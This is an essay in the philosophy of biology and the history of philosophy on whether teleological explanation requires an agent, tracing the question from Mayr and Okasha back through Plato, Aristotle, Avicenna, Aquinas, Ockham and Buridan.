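# Teleological Explanation and Whether It Requires an Agent

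## Explaining by a goal, and what counts as an agent

A teleological explanation (from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal) accounts for something by the result it is for. People often say, for example, that someone is walking to keep healthy or that a knife is sharp so that it will cut. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, in *Teleological and teleonomic, a new analysis* (1974), listed the words "function", "purpose" and "goal", and the phrase "in order to", as signs of such language in biology, as when biologists say that birds migrate in order to escape the winter. Doctors, psychologists and engineers also use these words constantly, though physicists mostly do without them. Philosophers have argued since Plato about what could make such explanations true.

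Teleological explanations are odd because they use something later to explain something earlier. An ordinary causal explanation runs from earlier to later, as when we say that a bird ate because it was hungry. The philosopher Michael Ruse, in Big Questions Online's *Do We Need Purposes in Biology?*, describes teleology as reversing this order, so that a future feeding explains something that already exists. This isn't puzzling when a person acts, because she has the result in mind, but it is much less clear how a result could explain anything when nobody has it in mind.

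Four cases help to test claims about goals and agents. In a thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a circuit, which runs the heating until the room is back at the set temperature. A bacterium swims in water with more food in one direction than another, and although drag and its own imprecise steering keep pushing it off course, it moves on average towards the food. A woman walks every evening for her health. A chess program searches possible continuations, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best score, and a commentator says that it gave up a rook in order to force mate.

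### Goal, function and purpose

A *goal* is the result that a whole system's behaviour is directed towards, whether or not the system achieves it. A *function* is what a part or trait is for; the heart's function, for example, is to pump blood. The thermostat's goal is a room at, say, 20 degrees, while its metal strip, as Matthew Tugby says in *Teleology* (2024), has the function of gauging temperature. Samir Okasha shows that the two ideas differ in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) by pointing out that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Antlers are not a behaviour or a process, so they cannot be directed towards a result.

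When a behaviour has both a goal and a function, the two are usually the same. Attracting mates, for example, is both the goal and the function of a bird's dance. But the two can differ, as in an example Okasha takes from the philosopher Larry Wright. Some freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial lamps show that this movement keeps the light around them roughly constant, so that is its goal. Wright thought its function was to provide a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha replies that the benefit is more likely escape from predators, but agrees that the movement's function differs from its goal.

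A goal is also more than an endpoint. Mayr (1992) complains in *The Idea of Teleology* that writers have used *telos* for any termination, so that the end of the rain becomes the *telos* of the rainstorm. Likewise, a function is more than a useful effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) observes that noses hold up spectacles, but nobody thinks that this is what noses are for. Most accounts of function also try to allow for failure. A heart that cannot pump still has pumping as its function, which is why it is a bad heart.

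*Purpose* is the loosest of the three words. It can mean a goal, a function or somebody's intention, and Mayr avoided it for animals and plants because it suggests human psychology. The word is still useful for distinguishing an *intrinsic* purpose, which a thing has of itself, from an *extrinsic* purpose, which a maker or user gives it. The thermostat's purpose is extrinsic, since a user who turns the dial to 15 makes 15 its goal. No maker or user gave the bacterium a goal, so its purpose, if it has one, looks intrinsic. The chess program is harder to classify. Programmers specified what counts as winning, and people disagree about whether a goal that arrived in this way could ever become the program's own.

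### Minimal, intentional and personal agents

"Agent" can be an even broader term than "purpose". A well-known textbook of artificial intelligence applies it to anything we can view as sensing its surroundings and acting on them. By that standard all four cases are agents, including the thermostat, and the claim that goals require agents rules out almost nothing.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde give a stricter definition in *Defining Agency* (2009). It describes the lowest grade of agency worth distinguishing, the *minimal agent*, which acts on its surroundings by its own standards but need not think. A minimal agent must meet three conditions. It must distinguish itself from its surroundings, without needing an observer to draw the boundary. It must be an active source of its interaction with them. And it must regulate that interaction by a norm that comes from itself, so that it can succeed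 or fail by that norm.

The condition about activity needs care, because when two things interact, each affects the other. Barandiaran and colleagues write $S$ for the state of the agent, $E$ for the state of the environment and $Q$ for the conditions under which they interact:

$$dS/dt = F_Q(S,E), \qquad dE/dt = G_Q(S,E)$$

To tell which side is the agent, we need a further equation besides these two, $\Delta p = H_T(S)$, where $p$ stands for some of the conditions in $Q$. It means that during some period $T$, the agent's own state changes the terms of the interaction. For example, a man who slips off a cliff and a man who dives from it fall in much the same way, but the diver used his own muscles to start the fall.

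The three conditions separate agents from non-agents fairly clearly. A bacterium that climbs a food gradient meets them all, since it builds and repairs its own membrane, powers its own movement, and keeps itself in existence by moving. A kitten fails when its mother warms it, because the mother does the work. A Parkinson's tremor fails because, although it comes from the person, it does not follow any norm of hers. Barandiaran and colleagues remark that people usually call robots agents only because their parts hold together and because a designer or onlooker judges that they perform well. The same is true of the thermostat.

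An *intentional agent* acts on beliefs and desires, or on states that play the same role. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that an action is something an agent does that is intentional under some description. The woman's walk is an action in this sense because she intends it as exercise, even though she doesn't intend it as a way of wearing out her shoes, which it also does. Behavior can be purposeful without being intentional in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* borrows an example from Harry Frankfurt, in which a spider crosses a table, controlling its legs to get from one place to another. We can say that the movements have an aim for the spider without assuming that it deliberated.

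It can be hard to tell from behavior alone which grade one is looking at. Scrub jays put off hiding food while other birds are watching, and the researchers who studied them insist that only beliefs and desires explain this. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way. This also looks like planning, but experiments that Okasha reports found that the spider follows a simple rule, turning one way or another according to the horizontal lines in its field of vision.

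*Personal agency* is a person's capacity to act for reasons they can consider and answer for. In Frankfurt's version, the person acts on a desire they identify with. The walker has personal agency too. She can ask whether her health is worth an hour of every evening, and if her family complains, she can defend the habit or drop it. The jay does nothing like this when it hides a seed, nor does the chess program when it gives up a rook.

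### What it could mean to require an agent

The claim that a goal requires an agent may mean that the concept of a goal includes the concept of an agent, as the concept of a debt includes that of someone who is owed. Andrew Woodfield's view, which Okasha cites, comes close to this. Woodfield holds that the core idea of having a goal is wanting something, and that people extend this idea to processes whose inner causes resemble wanting. On this reading, a goal without an agent is a contradiction, so no discovery about bacteria could show that one exists.

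Or she may mean that every goal comes from an agent. On this reading, a thermostat can have a goal because a householder set the dial. Even a bacterium could have one, provided that somebody designed bacteria.

Or her claim may be that people can understand goals only by thinking of agents. Okasha notes that many studies in experimental psychology suggest that humans, from early childhood, see intention and purpose even where there is none. If this is right, it explains why the bacterium looks to us as if it were trying to get somewhere, but it doesn't show that the bacterium has no goal. Similarly, if some creatures could think of heat only by imagining fire, the things around them could still be warm without burning.

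The answer also depends on what kind of agent is required. If a minimal agent is enough, the bacterium is not a counterexample to the claim that every goal has an agent as its source, because the bacterium is itself a minimal agent. If the agent must be a person, the bacterium is a counterexample unless it has no goal or a person is the source of its goal. Some of the disagreement over whether nature contains goals without agents is about which of these two claims is being made.

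### The goal that is never reached

An old objection to teleology is that it puts causes after their effects. If a woman's health tomorrow explains why she walks tonight, then a future state seems to cause a present action.

Goals often go unreached, but explanations that cite them still hold. In Ruse's example, a bird is about to eat a worm when a cat eats the bird. In Okasha's, a salmon is swimming home to a stream that has dried up. The salmon will never arrive, so its arrival can't cause the swimming, yet "it is swimming to its home stream" explains the swimming just as well. Tugby makes the same point about a knife whose function is to cut, even though it never cuts anything.

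Strictly, this argument covers only cases where the goal is not reached. Someone could still insist that in successful cases the future event causes the behavior. But suppose two salmon, alike in every respect, swim side by side until a bear catches one at the last bend, and the other gets home. Nothing differs between them before the bend, so whatever explains one salmon's swimming up to that point also explains the other's. That can't be the arrival, because one of them never arrives. I think this rules out the future event as the cause. It leaves open what does explain the swimming, and Tugby is right that unreached goals raise hard questions of their own.

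The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes four complaints against teleology in biology from Mayr: that it involves backward causation, brings in a special life-force, conflicts with explanation by mechanisms, and credits mindless things with minds. Mayr reported these complaints in order to answer them. In his 1992 paper, he grants that earlier vitalists deserved the charge of bad metaphysics, but denies that it applies to a Darwinian who says that a turtle swims ashore to lay her eggs. He adds that modern biologists accept physical and chemical explanation at the level of cells and molecules. He answers the complaint about backward causation by saying that a program, laid down in advance, guides the process. He answers the complaint about minds chiefly by choosing his words carefully. He calls such processes "goal-directed", which he considers purely descriptive, and leaves "intention"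 to the psychologists.

### The argument for an agent

A change of vocabulary will not satisfy anyone who thinks that a mind is the only thing that could do the job. The case for that view goes like this:

1. A goal lies ahead, and may never come about.
2. What does not yet exist can make a difference now only if something represents it.
3. Only an agent with a mind represents results as ends.
4. So a goal explains only where such an agent is at work, in the thing or behind it.

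It is a good argument, because the dried-up stream supports the opening premise and the human case makes the next two seem natural. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock (2024) describe a man who means to clear his yard of pinecones. He pictures the yard without them, stops for a snack, answers a text message, and eventually clears it. He has this picture before he starts work, when the clean yard does not yet exist. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel rejected the intentional view as a general account of goals, but he recognised its attraction: an intention comes before the act, so no cause has to come after its effect.

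The agent in the argument is an intentional one, but it need not be a person or the thing that has the goal. A thermostat meets the requirement for an agent because people make and use it. A bacterium is the problem case because it has no such makers or users.

Some deny premise 2 and say that something other than a representation can tie behaviour to a result that is still to come. McShea and Babcock propose that a large field does this by surrounding the moving thing and being present wherever it strays. The sound of a ship fills the water around a homing torpedo, and the food gradient surrounds the bacterium. Such a field exists now, so the explanation does not depend on a future result, and the field does not represent anything. The field alone is not enough, though, because a grain of sand in the same gradient goes nowhere in particular. Something about the bacterium must let the gradient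 guide it, and McShea and Babcock do give inner mechanisms a part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, critics find the theory too permissive to make sense of life in particular. Others who deny premise 2 hold that a trait is there because of what earlier traits of its kind did. Tugby appeals instead to powers that a thing has now, whether or not it ever exercises them.

One could also deny premise 3 and allow representation without a mind. Mayr's genetic program is a version of this, with the instructions written mainly in DNA. Okasha thinks the program is at best a metaphor, because what genes do depends so heavily on their surroundings, but he wants to keep the idea behind it. Cognitive scientists already describe organisms as having unconscious representations. A system could have an inner state that represents the goal, compare the goal with the current situation, and act to reduce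 the difference. Some animal behaviour works like this. It is far less certain that a tadpole's growth into a frog does, because the tadpole's genes would then have to represent the frog.

A defender of premise 3 will stress the words "as ends", since a photograph of a house represents the house but is not a plan to build one. That distinction is fair, but the chess program is a harder case. Before the first move, it contains a test for checkmate and a procedure that selects moves by where they lead. The defender must either say what a mind would add to make this count as representing a result as an end, or accept that it already counts, in which case the program has a mind or the premise is false. Pointing to the programmers explains how the test got there but does not settle which option is right.

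Those who accept the conclusion must still decide whether the bacterium has a goal. They can say that it has none, and that literal goals belong only to minds and to what minds direct. This view, *mentalism about goals*, implies that much of biology is literally false. Or they can say that the bacterium does have a goal and put a mind behind nature, as Plato did with his divine craftsman and William Paley did with his argument that living things, like watches, need a designer.

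The remaining option is to treat the goals of mindless things as a manner of speaking. Biologists say that female rats kill malformed pups because they know the pups will not survive and do not want to waste resources on them, and this description can be useful even if no one takes it literally. In the Big Questions Online essay, Ruse takes this view of biological purposes in general. He holds that people impose ends on organisms to make sense of them, and he credits the basic idea to Kant. He also recognizes that talking this way needs a justification, since it works for the plates on a stegosaurus's back but is absurd for the moon. His justification is that natural selection shaped the plates and not the moon. But that is a real difference, which existed before anyone spoke about either, and many philosophers of biology think it is enough to make the plates' function real.

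## Ends in nature according to Plato and Aristotle

Before Aristotle, Greek thinkers who explained the world by ends generally attributed those ends to a mind. Thomas Johansen, in *From Craft to Nature*, finds this pattern in several philosophers before Plato. Empedocles, for example, compared the force that forms living things to a painter mixing colours. But Plato was the first to try to say what kind of cause a craftsman is and how his aims explain the things he makes.

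### Plato's craftsman

In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates recalls hearing someone read from a book by Anaxagoras, who held that mind arranges everything. Socrates thought a mind would arrange things for the best, so he expected Anaxagoras to say whether the earth is flat or round and then explain why that shape is better. When he read the books himself, he was disappointed to find explanations in terms of air, ether and water.

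Socrates compares this with explaining why he is sitting in prison by describing his bones and sinews. He couldn't sit there without them, but they would have been in Megara or Boeotia long ago if he had thought it best to escape. He is there because the Athenians thought it best to condemn him and because he thinks it best to accept the penalty. The bones and sinews are only a condition without which this cause could not work.

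In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates argues that his bones can't explain why he stayed in prison, since they would have served equally well for running away. The argument is convincing about Socrates because he has opinions about what is best. It is less clear that the shape of the earth can be explained in a similar way, and Socrates admits that he never found anyone who could teach him such a cause for the world as a whole.

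In Plato's *Timaeus*, the main speaker describes a divine craftsman who is good, and therefore free of envy, and who wants everything to be as good as possible. He finds the visible world in disorderly motion and puts it in order, copying an eternal model. He reflects that a thing with reason is finer than a thing without it, and that nothing can have reason without a soul, so he gives the world both. On this account, an end in nature is something that an intelligence wanted and worked out how to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Plato's Timaeus* notes that this picture of a divinely created universe was controversial from the start.

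The craftsman has to work with materials that behave in their own ways. Plato has Timaeus explain sight as a stream of fire that flows out of the eye and merges with daylight. Timaeus counts this process as an auxiliary cause, along with heating and cooling, because it operates without thought. He says the real reason we have eyes is that god wanted us to watch the regular motions of the heavens and steady our own thinking by them. Johansen considers the auxiliary cause an advance on the *Phaedo* because it gives the physical process a place in the explanation, as something needed for the end. In the *Phaedo*, Socrates treated his bones as something he merely could not do without, but an auxiliary cause is more like a weaver's shuttle, which the weaver chooses because it suits the job.

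Plato could accept every step of the argument for an agent. The good state of the world is in the future, and it affects what happens because the craftsman has it in mind.

### The four causes

Plato's student Aristotle also held that there are ends in nature, but he looked for them inside natural things. In *Physics*, he says that a natural thing has within itself a source of movement and rest. A bed has no such source of its own, though its wood does. He borrows Antiphon's example of a planted bed, which, if it sprouted, would produce wood rather than another bed.

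Aristotle distinguishes four kinds of answer to the question "why?". Translators call them the four causes, although most people today would use the word "cause" for only one of them. For a house, the bricks and beams are the matter. The form is what makes these materials a house, and what a definition of a house would state. The builder is the moving cause, because he starts the change. Shelter is the *final cause*, the end for which the house is built.

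A child also has all four causes. In Aristotle's biology, the mother contributes the matter and the father is the moving cause. The form is what it is to be a human being, and the final cause is that same form in its mature state, an adult with the abilities that belong to humans. Aristotle says that the form, the end and the mover often coincide in this way, since "man generates man" and the father already has the form that the child is growing into. A builder, by contrast, has the form of a house only in his mind before he begins.

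Aristotle holds that the last stage of a process counts as an end only if it is also the best. He therefore calls it absurd for a poet to say that someone had reached the end for which he was born. Mayr later made the same complaint about people who treat the end of the rain as the *telos* of the rainstorm.

### Teeth and rain

Aristotle himself, drawing on Empedocles, sets out the case for accepting all of this about houses but denying it about living things. On this view, rain does not fall to make the corn grow. Vapour rises, cools and turns to water, which has to come down, and the corn happens to grow as a result. If the same rain rots a man's crop on the threshing floor, nobody thinks it fell for that purpose. Perhaps front teeth likewise come up sharp and back teeth broad by necessity, and it is a coincidence that they are good for cutting and grinding food. Animals whose parts happened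 to fit together survived, while others, such as Empedocles' oxen with human faces, died out.

Aristotle accepts that some coincidences are useful. A tripod may fall over, land on its feet and serve as a seat, but it didn't fall for the sake of that. He thinks teeth are different, because they grow in the same way always or for the most part, and nothing that happens by chance does. He says we don't put frequent rain in winter down to chance, though we would in the hottest part of summer. If teeth must be either a coincidence or for the sake of something, and they aren't a coincidence, then they are for the sake of something.

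The weak point in Aristotle's argument is the claim that the arrangement of teeth cannot be a coincidence because it is regular. Margaret Scharle (2015), in *Man from man but not bed from bed*, explains why the opponent need not accept this. If Aristotle means that teeth have always come up this way, the opponent denies it, since he thinks that badly arranged animals were once common. If Aristotle means only that teeth come up this way now, the opponent agrees, but he thinks that an arrangement can be regular now and still be due to chance. Darwin later gave this reply much better support.

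Some scholars think Aristotle simply assumes what he needs. According to Scharle, John Cooper thinks the argument depends on Aristotle's belief that species are eternal, which Empedocles rejected. Alan Code thinks Aristotle needs only the weaker claim that whenever a front tooth forms in a human being, it is always or nearly always suitable for biting. Scharle answers that Aristotle's opponent believes only in the natures of earth, air, fire and water. He doesn't recognise humans as a real kind, so he can object that Aristotle finds human teeth useful only because he grouped together the creatures with useful teeth.

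Aristotle's choice between coincidence and purpose also leaves out regular results that come about by necessity and are not for anything. The opponent said at the start that rain falls by necessity, and Aristotle himself allows such results elsewhere. Scharle cites his view that bile is a by-product of the liver's work and is neither purposeful nor a coincidence. She concludes that he offers the choice only for things like teeth, which even the opponent admits look purposeful. This restriction makes the premise more reasonable, but the opponent can still say that teeth come up as they do because animals with badly arranged teeth died.

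### Ends without deliberation

Aristotle has other arguments that do not depend on how often things happen. He says the clearest cases are animals other than humans, which make things without skill, inquiry or deliberation. People wonder whether spiders and ants work by intelligence or by some other power. But plants also grow leaves that shade their fruit and roots that go down towards nourishment. If the swallow builds its nest and the spider its web both by nature and for an end, and plants grow in the same way, then there are ends in nature.

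Anyone who thinks that an end needs a mind must either credit Aristotle's spider with intelligence or deny that its web is for anything. Crediting plants with intelligence is even harder. But an opponent who thinks that teeth only look purposeful will say the same about webs and roots, so the examples make ends without minds plausible but do not prove that they exist.

Aristotle then answers people who deny that something has a purpose unless they see an agent deliberating. He says that craft does not deliberate either, and that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, the wood would turn into a ship by nature. Craftsmen do deliberate, but Johansen takes Aristotle to mean that the craft itself determines the method. A baker may wonder how much longer to leave the dough on a cold day, but she doesn't normally deliberate about how to make bread.

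On this reading, Aristotle argues that skilled work is for an end but does not require deliberation, so an end does not require deliberation. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that an end requires no knowledge, desire or mind, since a shipbuilder who never stops to deliberate still knows what a ship is and wants to build one. Aristotle has to rely on the spider and the plant for that stronger conclusion.

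Aristotle says that nature is most like a doctor who heals himself. Usually the source of a change is outside the thing that changes, as a builder is separate from the house and a doctor from the patient. When a doctor treats himself, the source is in the thing that changes. But he is both doctor and patient only by accident, since being a patient is not what gives him his knowledge of medicine. An acorn is different because containing the source of its own growth is part of being an acorn.

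### What an end makes necessary

The opponent was right that heat, cold and weight have necessary effects, and Aristotle agrees, but he thinks the opponent gives this necessity the wrong place in the explanation. The opponent is like someone who explains a wall by saying that stones go to the bottom because they are heavy and wood goes to the top because it is light. A wall does need materials like these, but they are there because somebody needed shelter, and their weight does not arrange them into a wall.

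Aristotle calls the necessity that he has in mind hypothetical. A saw has to be made of iron if it is to cut, but no one has to make a saw, and iron doesn't have to become one. Johansen states the contrast as a pair of conditionals, with $E$ for the end and $M$ for the matter:

$$\text{Aristotle: if } E, \text{ then necessarily } M \qquad\qquad \text{the opponent: if } M, \text{ then necessarily } E$$

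Johansen finds the idea already in Plato, who has Timaeus say that feeding the appetites is necessary if mortals are to exist. Johansen also points out that all of Aristotle's examples in this chapter come from craft. They show what necessity is like wherever there are ends, but they can't show that living things have ends. Aristotle needs the argument about teeth or the one about spiders to show that.

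The conditional "if a saw is to cut, it must be iron" does not cause an iron saw to exist. One gets made because a smith starts from the saw he wants and reasons back to the metal it requires. Aristotle says that the end is a starting point "of the reasoning, not of the action". In an embryo nobody is reasoning, so something else must get the right materials into the right places.

### Whether the craftsman comes back

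Because so many of Aristotle's examples are about craft, he may seem to rely on the craftsman he has removed from nature. In a 1987 paper on this worry, Sarah Broadie argues, as Johansen reports it, that Aristotle tends to take the psychology out of craft. Craft as he describes it has a fixed end and a fixed series of steps, and the craftsman's thoughts and wishes hardly matter. Broadie regards this as a problem because Aristotle seems to have distorted craft to make it resemble nature. Johansen agrees that the psychology is missing but thinks Aristotle inherited this picture from Plato, for whom any true craftsman reproduces an unchanging form. David Sedley rejects Broadie and Johansen's reading of Aristotle's remark about deliberation.

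Broadie's point leads to a dilemma for Aristotle. Everyone agrees that a builder works for an end, partly because builders know what they are making. If Aristotle keeps this knowledge in his comparison of nature with craft, nature lacks the feature that made building a clear case. If he leaves it out, craft resembles nature much more closely, but an opponent need not admit that craft without a knowing craftsman is for an end.

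David Charles raised a related difficulty. An agent notices when circumstances change and finds another way to the goal, while a thing that acts by its nature may have only one pattern of behaviour. Aristotle does not clearly separate the two. Johansen replies that this matters little for craft, which consists largely of set procedures. That reply works for baking ordinary bread, but less well for medicine, because patients differ.

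Aristotle's best defence is his view that craft imitates nature, rather than the reverse, and sometimes completes what nature can't finish. If so, the builder's work is a special case of a more general process that a form guides from beginning to end. Craft is a useful illustration because it is easier to say what an axe is for than what a snail is for. Cooper accordingly denies that the comparison with craft is central to Aristotle's theory. But this defence works only if Aristotle can say what guides the process when there is no builder.

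### What a natural end is

Allan Gotthelf gave an influential interpretation of Aristotle's natural ends in the 1970s. On his reading, an embryo grows for the sake of the adult because it has an irreducible potential for the adult's form. By "irreducible" he means that the potential is more than the sum of what the embryo's earth, air, fire and water would do by their own natures. Whether natural ends exist therefore depends partly on what matter can do. If the properties of its materials were enough to explain an embryo's growth, the embryo would have no such potential, and Aristotle would be wrong about its end.

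Other scholars put the good of the organism first. According to Scharle, Lindsay Judson holds that a proper account of how animals come to be must mention that the arrangement of their teeth serves their lives. Aristotle supports this emphasis when he says that one way to answer a "why" question is to show that it is better so, given the essential nature of the thing. This reading also easily explains why growing up is an end and growing old isn't, though both happen to animals very regularly. Gotthelf's defenders can reply that ageing is the loss of a form and not the development of one. The two sides still disagree about whether maturity is the animal's end because it is good for the animal, or good for the animal because it is the end.

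Martha Nussbaum and others stress that a final cause explains without adding a further force. Aristotle's remark that the form, the end and the mover often coincide fits this reading. The father starts the child's growth and the materials behave as such materials do, so the end does not have to supply a force of its own. The end explains why these materials come together in this order, when they could have formed many other things. Gotthelf could agree, since a potential for form is not an additional force either. But Aristotle calls nature "a cause that operates for a purpose", so concluding that ends are merely a convenient way to think about organisms goes beyond what he says.

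### Whether rain has an end

Most scholars think that Aristotle's natural ends belong to plants and animals, and to the elements at most so far as they serve living things. But his own example of winter rain raises a problem for this reading. If winter rain is not a coincidence, and everything must be either a coincidence or for something, then winter rain is for something. David Furley defended this conclusion in the 1980s. Sedley extended it, arguing that rain serves the crops and the crops serve human beings. A passage in Aristotle's *Politics* suggests that other living things exist for our sake, but Judson and other critics doubt that it should carry much weight in interpreting the *Physics*.

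The inference also assumes that everything is either a coincidence or for a purpose, and the case of bile suggests that Aristotle did not believe this. Scharle adds that the opponent offered the growth of corn as an obvious example of a result that is not the purpose of rain, so merely reminding him that it rains more in winter would not change his mind.

Scharle still thinks that winter rain has an end, but one unrelated to corn. Water rises as vapour when the sun is near and falls again in winter when the sun is further away, so each winter's rain prepares for the next. In this cycle, the water imitates the circular motion of the heavens, which in turn imitates the activity of the prime mover, Aristotle's unmoving divine source of motion. Summer rain is not part of such a cycle. Animals also form a continuous series, each generation producing the next, and Scharle argues that an opponent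 who admits that winter rain is no coincidence must admit the same about them. The opponent could admit this, however, and still say that both series continue by necessity.

Mariska Leunissen objects that the sun's retreat makes the water fall, and that the sun does not retreat in order to bring rain. Scharle replies that a thing's nature can be for an end without being what sets the thing moving. If Scharle is right, Aristotle recognised ends even where there is no minimal agent, since rain does not regulate anything by a standard of its own. A plant or an animal comes much closer to being such an agent, so a theory that limits ends to living things separates ends from agency less completely.

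### The form that already exists

Aristotle accepts that a goal lies in the future and may never be reached. He compares deformed animals to mistakes such as writing a word incorrectly or pouring out the wrong dose of medicine. In each case, a process directed at an end failed to reach it.

Aristotle rejects premise 2, that something which does not yet exist can make a difference now only if something represents it. The adult that an embryo may become does not exist yet, but its form already does. The father has this form and passes it on, and from then on it guides the embryo's growth from within. The form of a house also exists before the house, but in the builder's mind, which is why a house needs a builder who knows what he is making. For Aristotle, then, having a form in mind is only one way for the form to exist in advance. He can even agree that only minds represent results as ends,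 because a parent can pass on the adult form just by being an adult, without representing it.

This explains what guides growth when there is no builder, at least for organisms with parents. But the father got his form from his own father, and so on back. Aristotle believed that species are eternal, so in his view there was never a first human being. If species have a beginning, as Empedocles thought and as biologists now know, something else must explain how their forms first arose. Thomas Aquinas later accepted that natural things have ends of their own, but argued that things without minds can reach those ends only if a mind directs them.

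## Ends that need a directing mind, from Avicenna to Leibniz

Aristotle could say that a form guides an embryo's growth because the father already has that form. His readers in the Islamic world and medieval Europe asked how an end could be a cause when it comes last, and most of their answers located the end in a mind.

### How an end can come first

Avicenna (Ibn Sīnā, who died in 1037) asked in the *Metaphysics* of his *Book of Healing* why the end is called a prior cause when it is the effect of all the other causes. For example, a shelter is the end for which a builder works, but it exists only after the builder has finished with the bricks.

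Avicenna separated what a thing is from the fact that it exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Arabic and Islamic Thought* explains that, for him, the end comes last in existence but first in "thingness", or essence. What a shelter is leads the builder to lay bricks, and laying them brings a shelter into existence. The end is therefore a cause in its essence and an effect in its existence. *Notes on Avicenna's Concept of Thingness (šay'iyya)* argues for keeping the word "thingness", which is odd enough that an editor might suspect a copyist's error for "causality".

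Avicenna added that the essence of the end is a cause only if it occurs "as an image in the soul, or as something analogous to that". He needed the second alternative because he thought natural bodies without awareness also move towards ends. Some of his Latin readers passed over it and concluded that only things with cognition can act for an end.

Some of his Arabic readers understood him the same way. Fakhr al-Dīn al-Rāzī complained that the account fits only agents with cognition, and al-Ṭūsī replied that the nature of a body might have a kind of prior awareness, and so an end. Al-Ghazālī had already denied that a stone has such awareness, and therefore that it has an end. He said that it "seeks" the centre of the earth only figuratively, because seeking something involves knowing what one seeks.

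Avicenna thought that an agent could have an end without noticing it. In reply to the objection that a man playing with his beard has no purpose, he said the man has an unconscious desire for pleasure.

Averroes (Ibn Rushd, 1126–1198) disagreed with Avicenna about what to call the final cause. When a man thinks of the bathhouse, wants to go and sets off, Avicenna would call the bathhouse in his mind the final cause. Averroes calls this an efficient cause, meaning one that sets things moving, and says that the end is the real bathhouse in the town. Pasnau (2020), in *Teleology in the Later Middle Ages*, considers the dispute mainly verbal, since both sides agree that the man wants a real bath and walks because he has one in mind. That seems right about the bather, but Averroes' wording made it easier for later philosophers to say that a human purpose is just one more efficient cause.

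### The Fifth Way

Thomas Aquinas gives five arguments for God's existence near the start of his *Summa Theologiae* (part I, question 2, article 3). The last, known as the Fifth Way, starts from ends in nature:

1. Things without knowledge, such as natural bodies, act always or nearly always in the same way, so as to get the best result.
2. So they reach their ends by design and not by chance.
3. Whatever lacks knowledge tends to an end only if something with knowledge and intelligence directs it, as an archer directs an arrow.
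4. So there is an intelligent being who directs all natural things to their ends, and we call this being God.

Aquinas's argument applies even to simple things such as fire and falling stones, whereas William Paley's later argument from watches is about complicated organs. Aquinas's first two steps resemble Aristotle's argument about teeth and have the same weakness, because a result can be regular without being either an accident or an aim. The premises also don't show that a single mind directs everything, since different things could have different directors, just as different arrows can have different archers.

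The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Aquinas defends later in the *Summa*, in a passage that Pasnau discusses. He argues that every agent must be set on some definite effect, or it would no more do one thing than another. A rational agent can set itself on an effect because it understands what an end is. A thing without reason lacks this understanding and can't order anything to an end, so something else must do the ordering. Aquinas reads Aristotle's remark about shipbuilding similarly. The art could be in the wood if a shipbuilder were able to put it there, and God does put such an art into natural things.

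This defence assumes that tending toward one effect is the same as being directed to it as an end. Water tends to run downhill, but that alone doesn't show that the bottom of the hill is its goal. Someone who doubts the assumption has no reason yet to ask who directs the water.

Al-Kindī had already used a hunter's arrow in the ninth century, long before Aquinas, to show how a nearby cause depends on a remote one. The arrow is also an awkward example, because nothing in an arrow favours the target over the tree beside it, and an archer who turns a little will hit the tree. An acorn, by contrast, grows into an oak whoever plants it. Aquinas knew this, and says elsewhere in the *Summa* that an archer forces a motion on the arrow, whereas God gives a thing its nature. But if the acorn has an inclination of its own, that inclination already accounts for its growth, and a mind is needed only to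 explain where the inclination came from.

Modern readers disagree about whether such an end belongs to the acorn. Pasnau describes Aquinas's natural ends as extrinsic, because they depend on God's intention. The philosopher Robert Koons, who defends the Fifth Way today, insists that Aquinas makes them immanent, or internal to the thing. Both descriptions can be right if Pasnau's is about where the inclination comes from and Koons's is about where it is located. The chess program, with its built-in test for checkmate, raised the same difficulty.

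Koons also concedes in *Design and Teleology*, regarding the third premise, that a thing could without contradiction have an immanent purpose but no designer. He therefore treats the Fifth Way as an inference to the best explanation. The universe contains perhaps $10^{80}$ fundamental particles, but they fall into only a few dozen kinds, and every member of a kind has the same precise dispositions. Koons thinks a creator best explains this order.

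On this version, an end without a directing mind is possible but unlikely, and the argument is only as strong as the case against rival views. One rival view is that natural things simply have the natures they have, and explanation stops there. William of Ockham thought that we could establish no more than this by reason alone.

### Ockham's fire and Buridan's swallow

Ockham, an English Franciscan of the early fourteenth century, agreed that people understand and desire ends, and as a Christian he believed that God has a plan for everything. But he denied that philosophy can prove that fire or rain is aimed at anything. Fire heats wood rather than cooling it, he thought, because that is the nature of fire. In his *Quodlibetal Questions* he says that, for someone who strictly follows reason, the question "for the sake of what" has "no place in natural actions".

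Ockham had found Aristotle's arguments conclusive only for free agents, whose behaviour, unlike the rest of nature's, isn't uniform. Aristotle and Aquinas took a regular good result as evidence of an end, but for Ockham, if a thing always does the same in the same conditions, its nature explains everything it does. An end can explain something more only when a person could have acted otherwise. One can still ask why fire has the nature it has, but that question doesn't show that the answer is a purpose.

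He wasn't always so firm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Causation* finds no uniform position in his many discussions. He often speaks of final causes in nature, and it is unclear whether they explain anything that efficient causes don't.

Ockham agreed with Averroes about ends that do not yet exist. He thought that an end causes by being desired and need not exist when its effect occurs. John Buridan, who taught in Paris in the fourteenth century, rejected this, writing that "that which is nothing is the cause of nothing" (translated by Åkerlund, 2023, in *Models of Finality*).

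Buridan's example is a doctor who means to heal Socrates. The doctor's intention can't depend on Socrates' future health, because that health doesn't exist yet and, if Socrates is incurable, never will. Buridan therefore distinguishes the person for whose sake the doctor acts from the result the doctor brings about. Socrates can be a genuine final cause because he exists, while his recovery is an effect.

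This solves the problem of the incurable patient, but Åkerlund points out that a doctor may also be mistaken about whether there is a patient. If the doctor packs a bag for someone who never existed, only the doctor's own idea can be the final cause, as with Avicenna's image in the soul. The difficulty doesn't affect the case that mattered most to Buridan, in which God directs everything towards God.

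Buridan also reconsidered Aristotle's example of the swallow. He believed that a swallow that mates, nests and lays eggs knows no more about its future chicks than a tree knows about its fruit. The chicks depend on the nest, not the other way round. The swallow acts because of its form and nature, together with the heavenly bodies at that time of year and God's wisdom.

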